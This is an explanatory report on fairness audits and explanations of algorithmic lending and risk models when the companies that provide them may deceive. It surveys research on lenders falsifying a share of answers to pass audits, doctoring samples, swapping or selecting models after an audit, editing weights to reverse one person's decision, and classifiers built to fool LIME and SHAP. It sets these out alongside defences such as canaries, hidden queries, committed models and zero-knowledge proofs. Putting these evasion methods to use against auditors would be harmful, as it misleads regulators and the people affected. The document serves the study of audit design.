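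In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders that refuse credit to give their reasons in an adverse action notice. *Circular 2023-03* (2023), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, explained how this applies to algorithms. It said that a lender could rely on the checklist in the official sample forms only if the reasons it gave were specific and were the principal ones.

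The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with a 2022 circular on credit decisions made with complex algorithms and dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB said that it wanted to reduce the burden on companies, that guidance is generally not binding, and that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final." The Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give reasons, but the withdrawal removed the regulator's account of what counts as a good enough reason from an algorithm. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the CFPB issued a new circular on the subject in May 2026. It is weak evidence of a change in federal guidance, because it is a trade column and Liput runs a company that sells risk-management tools.

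An accurate reason for a rejection can still conceal unfair lending. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A notice that cites a short rental history may give the true reason without letting the applicant see that this reason affects one group much more than another.

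None of these laws requires anyone to verify an explanation before the applicant receives it. The GDPR comes closest, because the explanation must describe what the company actually did and the authorities can demand the information needed to check it. In practice, they usually do so only after someone complains. The Austrian customer won her case against Dun & Bradstreet over a €10 phone contract in October 2019, but more than five years later the courts were still deciding what the company had to tell her.

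## Audits that assume the provider may deceive

An auditor who doesn't trust a lender's explanations can ignore them, send the model a set of applications, and compare its decisions for two groups. This would have exposed the disguised classifiers that fooled LIME and SHAP. But a lender usually knows when an auditor is testing it and can give the auditor different answers from the ones it gives customers.

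A lender may not have to falsify many of its model's answers to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor submits applications from 500 men and 500 women and allows a gap of 5 percentage points between their approval rates. The model approves 300 men (60%) and 200 women (40%), a gap of 20 points. If the lender changes 75 of the women's refusals to approvals, or 7.5% of all the answers, the women's rate rises to 55% and the lender passes without changing the model.

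Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, prove the general rule. The number of altered answers $m$ must satisfy

$$m\ge\big\lceil(|d|-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}\big\rceil$$

where $d$ is the true gap, $\varepsilon$ is the limit and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group. With 900 men and 100 women, 15 altered answers could be enough, so an auditor should test groups of similar size.

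The auditor can also include some canaries, which are applications whose real answers the auditor already knows, perhaps because someone submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the lender alters a canary's answer, the auditor catches it. With $k$ canaries among $n$ applications, the chance of this is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^{k}$$

where $q$ is the chance that the lender fails to recognise a canary. If $q$ is 0.8, ten canaries would catch the lender in the example 46% of the time, and 50 would catch it 95% of the time. But canaries can be expensive to obtain, especially for loans, where each one needs a believable credit history.

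### Hiding which answers count

In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues proposed an audit in which the lender can't tell which answers the auditor will read. It uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching an entry from a database without revealing which one.

1. The lender and the auditor agree on a large set of applications, say 5,000 from men and 5,000 from women.
2. The lender runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers, so that it can't change them later.
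3. The auditor picks 1,000 applications at random, adds the canaries, and retrieves only those answers.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and checks the canaries.

The lender now has to alter 750 answers to bring the gap across the whole set down to 5 points. Even then, a random sample of 500 men and 500 women would show a gap above 5 points about half the time. If the lender alters 1,000 answers and closes the gap completely, it will pass about nine times in ten. With ten canaries, the auditor would catch the lender 57% of the time, compared with 46% in the ordinary audit.

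The improvement is modest because the chance of detection depends on the share of answers altered, and 750 of 10,000 is the same share as 75 of 1,000. The lender alters a larger share only if it wants a safety margin. The table shows some of the published results with 50 canaries for a lender that wants to hide half of its gap.

| Dataset and groups | Answers altered, ordinary audit | Answers altered, hidden audit | Caught, ordinary audit | Caught, hidden audit |
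|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Default Credit, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| HateDay (tweets), language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Godinot and colleagues report that hiding the queries often roughly doubles the chance of detection, but this largely follows from their set-up. They assume the lender wants at least an 80% chance of passing. In all seven of their tests, the safety margin their formula requires is larger than the limit itself, so they have the lender close the entire gap instead of half of it. A lender willing to risk failing could alter about the same share of answers as before. Their theorem also proves that a certain number of alterations is enough to pass reliably, but it doesn't rule out that fewer would be enough.

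The method needs little extra computing. After some preparation, retrieving one answer from a database large enough for about a million yes-or-no answers took about a millisecond. The lender's main burden is running its model on the larger set. The lender must also agree to take part, and the cryptography doesn't force it to commit to the answers that customers actually get, which only the canaries test.

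### Checking a sample against the full records

Some auditors work from a sample of records that the company sends, without querying the model. In work first posted in July 2025, Lafargue and colleagues tested whether a supervisor who can see the company's full dataset would notice a doctored sample. They measured fairness by the ratio of two groups' rates of favourable decisions, which a common rule requires to be at least 0.8.

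The supervisor compares the sample with the full data using seven statistical tests. The company knows the tests and searches for the fairest-looking sample that passes all of them. The table shows the best ratio the company achieved with samples of 10% and 20% of the data.

| Dataset | Real ratio | 10% sample | 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| US census, income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
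| US census, travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| US census, public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |

On two other datasets, the ratio never rose above 0.53. The company could reach 0.8 on three of the seven datasets, even with the larger sample. The fraud data were easy to doctor because only about 1% of cases have a positive outcome, so changing a few records moves the ratio a lot.

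These tests can miss a manipulated sample, and they will flag some honest ones. Each test has a false alarm rate of 5%. Since the supervisor treats a single failed test as manipulation, an honest company would fail between 5% and 35% of the time, depending on how much the tests overlap. A supervisor with the full dataset could calculate the real ratio instead. The tests seem most useful for showing that a company misled its auditor, which is a separate offence from having an unfair model.

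### What a company can change after it passes

A company can also answer an audit honestly and then replace the model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much damage this could do if the new model has to give the same answers as the old one only for the people in the audit. They prove that the company can always widen the gap between two groups by at least

$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

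where $B$ is the number of people the auditor checks and $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group. $N$ is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, meaning those it refuses in the favoured group and those it accepts in the other.

Suppose a lender has 5,000 male and 5,000 female applicants and approves 55% of the men and 50% of the women. The lender could widen the gap by approving the 2,250 men it now refuses and refusing the 2,500 women it now approves, so $N$ is 4,750. If the auditor checks 1,000 people, the gap can grow by 75 percentage points, from 5 to 80, even if the auditor chooses the best 1,000 to check. To limit the growth to 5 points, the auditor would have to check 4,500 people.

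The bound assumes a company that cares only about widening the gap and can build any model it likes, even one that approves nearly all the men and hardly any women regardless of income. No real lender would want such a model. When Verma and colleagues tried to widen the gap with logistic regressions and neural networks, it widened by less than the bound. Larger audits reduced the manipulation but didn't eliminate it.

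A cryptographic commitment to one model would prevent the swap, but only if the provider makes it before seeing the audit cases. Luck and colleagues also adapted their doctored training data to fairness audits. The provider gives the audit cases random labels and labels the near-copies of those cases according to the sensitive feature. A decision tree trained on this data looks fair in the audit but decides by race or sex for nearly everyone else. Comparing the training data with the audit data may not expose the trick, because the provider can add more copies of the audit cases until the two datasets look alike.

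### Picking a model to change one decision

Comparisons between groups won't reveal that a company changed its model to refuse one particular person. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a company can do this. Models with nearly the same accuracy often disagree about individuals, so a company can train many of them and keep one that gives the decision it wants. It can also edit a finished model directly.

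Editing works because many models end with a simple weighted sum. The model turns each person $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, such as which leaves of its decision trees the person falls into, and multiplies the list by a set of weights. The company looks for a change to the weights, $d$, such that

$$d\cdot\phi(x)=\Delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad d\cdot\phi(x')=0\ \text{ for every other person } x'$$

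where $\Delta$ is the change it wants in the target's raw score. If two people's lists are (1, 0) and (1, 1), adding 3 to the second weight raises the second person's score by 3 and leaves the first person's alone. With more people, this works for everyone when the model has enough weights that nobody's list is a combination of other people's lists.

Chou and colleagues tried both methods on COMPAS, Adult Income, German Credit and HELOC, a dataset of applicants for home-equity credit. They required the new model's average squared error to stay within 1% of the original's. Editing let them reverse the decision for all but one person in their validation data.

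Selection is less powerful but harder to detect. Researchers trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models for each dataset and counted the people for whom at least one acceptable model reversed the decision. They then repeated the count with four more requirements, including one on group fairness.

| Dataset | Reversible, one accuracy measure | Reversible, four more requirements |
|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 12.8% | 9.3% |
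| COMPAS | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Adult Income | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German Credit | 48.5% | 35.0% |

No single model reversed all these decisions. But a company in a dispute with one customer needs only one model that goes its way. Whether an auditor could catch the company depends on what the auditor gets to see:

| What the auditor gets | Edited model | Selected model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Passes | Passes |
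| The above, plus queries | Passes | Passes |
| The above, plus training data and code | Caught | Passes |
| The above, plus a search plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

The table assumes that companies avoid outright lies, which carry penalties, but will describe an edit vaguely as "post-processing". An auditor with the training data and code can detect an edit by rebuilding the original model. The auditor can't detect selection this way, because the chosen model does come from that code. Only a specific plan exposes selection. If the plan lets the company train thousands of models without fixing how it will choose between them, the company can still pick the one it likes.

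Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards. All the fields they covered required some documentation, but none required companies to register a plan. The paper recommends registration for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court. Models in daily use change too often for that, so the paper suggests that companies keep dated versions of them. A rejected loan applicant could then contest the decision using the version that made it, instead of a newer one that the lender may have chosen after she complained.

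### Proving that an explanation was computed honestly

A bank won't give a rejected applicant its code or training data. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a proof that she could check herself. The bank first commits to its model and to LIME's settings. With each decision, it sends a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows, without revealing the model, that the explanation came from running LIME correctly on the committed model.

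LIME's random copies of her application depend on two secret numbers, one from the bank and one from her, so the bank can't keep changing the seed until it gets an explanation it likes. To save time, the proof only confirms that the slopes are very close to the best possible fit, rather than repeating LIME's fitting step.

For small neural networks with two layers of 16 units each, creating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it took at most 0.12 seconds. The proof was no larger than 13 KB. This would be practical for a loan decision, though larger models would presumably take longer.

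Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't protect her from a model built to produce harmless-looking explanations. Anyone who ran LIME correctly on the disguised COMPAS classifier from 2020, for example, would find that race had no weight, and the proof would certify this. Yadav and colleagues say that preventing such attacks requires a proof that the bank trained the model properly. That should expose a training objective that also penalizes explanations that are revealing, but a bank might get around it by doctoring the training data, as in the attacks by Luck and colleagues.

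Even a correct explanation of an honest model may reveal very little. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start with all the models that the applicant considers possible and that would give her this decision, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. The explanation rules some of them out and leaves a smaller set, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. They call the explanation informative if, for some sample size,

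$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big)>0$$

where $S$ is a random sample of other cases and $|_S$ means that only the models' answers on those cases count. In other words, the explanation has to rule out at least one way in which the bank might be treating other people. This is a very low bar.

SHAP values can't clear the bank if its model could be a decision tree of any depth. Her SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its answers for cases that share at least one exact value with hers. A deep enough tree can treat those cases separately from everyone else's, so whatever her SHAP values are, the bank could be making any pattern of decisions about the other people in the sample. But if she knows the tree has, say, at most five levels, the same SHAP values become informative. Counterfactuals have a similar problem unless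 the bank guarantees that it has found the closest one, or the model is simple.

These are worst-case results. Most lenders don't build trees that isolate one applicant from everyone else, and someone who trusts that a lender trained an ordinary model can reasonably learn something from SHAP. An auditor who suspects deception can't assume the model is ordinary and would need evidence that it is simple.

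### Models that people can read

A lender could avoid many of these problems by using a model simple enough to publish. Günther and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Cynthia Rudin called for an end to post hoc explanations because they can be "misleading and often wrong". If the bank in the earlier loan example published its scorecard, everyone could see the 12 points for being a man, and each applicant could add up her own points to check that the bank had used it. Most of the law students in the bail experiment rejected the model when they saw its actual rules.

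A short scorecard is also hard to edit so that it refuses one particular applicant. It has only a few weights, so changing them would nearly always change other people's scores too.

But a readable model can discriminate through a stand-in for race, such as postcode, so the auditor still has to compare outcomes. The lender can also search many scorecards of similar accuracy for one that looks harmless, so registering the search in advance would help with simple models too.

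A model also needs more than a simple formula to count as simple. In an additive model, each input contributes its own amount to the score, and SHAP recovers those amounts relative to their averages. Yet Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative even for additive models if the amounts can jump without limit. An applicant who learns that her income of €30,000 lowered her score by ten points would learn nothing about how an income of €30,001 affects the score. The lender would have to publish the whole schedule of points, and it would have to be short enough to read.

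Some lenders will refuse because they consider their models trade secrets. Others may find that a readable model is less accurate, though this depends on the data. For some tasks, such as diagnosing pneumonia from an X-ray, there may be no good readable alternative, because adding up points for individual pixels doesn't work.

### Cases outside the laboratory

Companies seem to have been publicly caught deliberately manipulating an AI explanation or confidence score only rarely. This is weak evidence that they don't do it, because a company that chooses a convenient model or a convenient true explanation leaves little for an outsider to find. Chou and colleagues write that it may be impossible to tell how often companies exploit the choice between models.

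There are clearer examples of wrong explanations. Dun & Bradstreet gave the Austrian phone customer information that contradicted its own rating of her, though the case was about what the company had to disclose, not whether it had meant to mislead her. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou of the reasons TikTok gives for recommending videos. Many of the reasons didn't fit what the researchers' automated accounts had done. The study shows that a widely used product gave people wrong explanations, but not that TikTok did so intentionally.

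The closest documented case of deliberate gaming involves an audit of advertisements in Meta's public Ad Library, where anyone can search for ads on Facebook and Instagram. According to a Reuters investigation of internal documents, republished by Carrier Management (2025), Meta realised that Japanese regulators were searching the library as a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam ads. As Godinot and colleagues summarise the report, Meta then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads it found. The documents also describe making scam ads "not findable" and a "global playbook" for stalling rules on verifying advertisers, according to another republication, Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026).

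Meta spokesman Andy Stone disputed this account, telling The Blaze that removing scam ads from the library was not misleading. Deleting the ads did protect some users, but if Meta mainly removed those that regulators were likely to find, the regulators' searches would have understated the problem. Godinot and colleagues use the case to motivate their hidden audit, since Meta could target its clean-up only because it could see what people were searching for.
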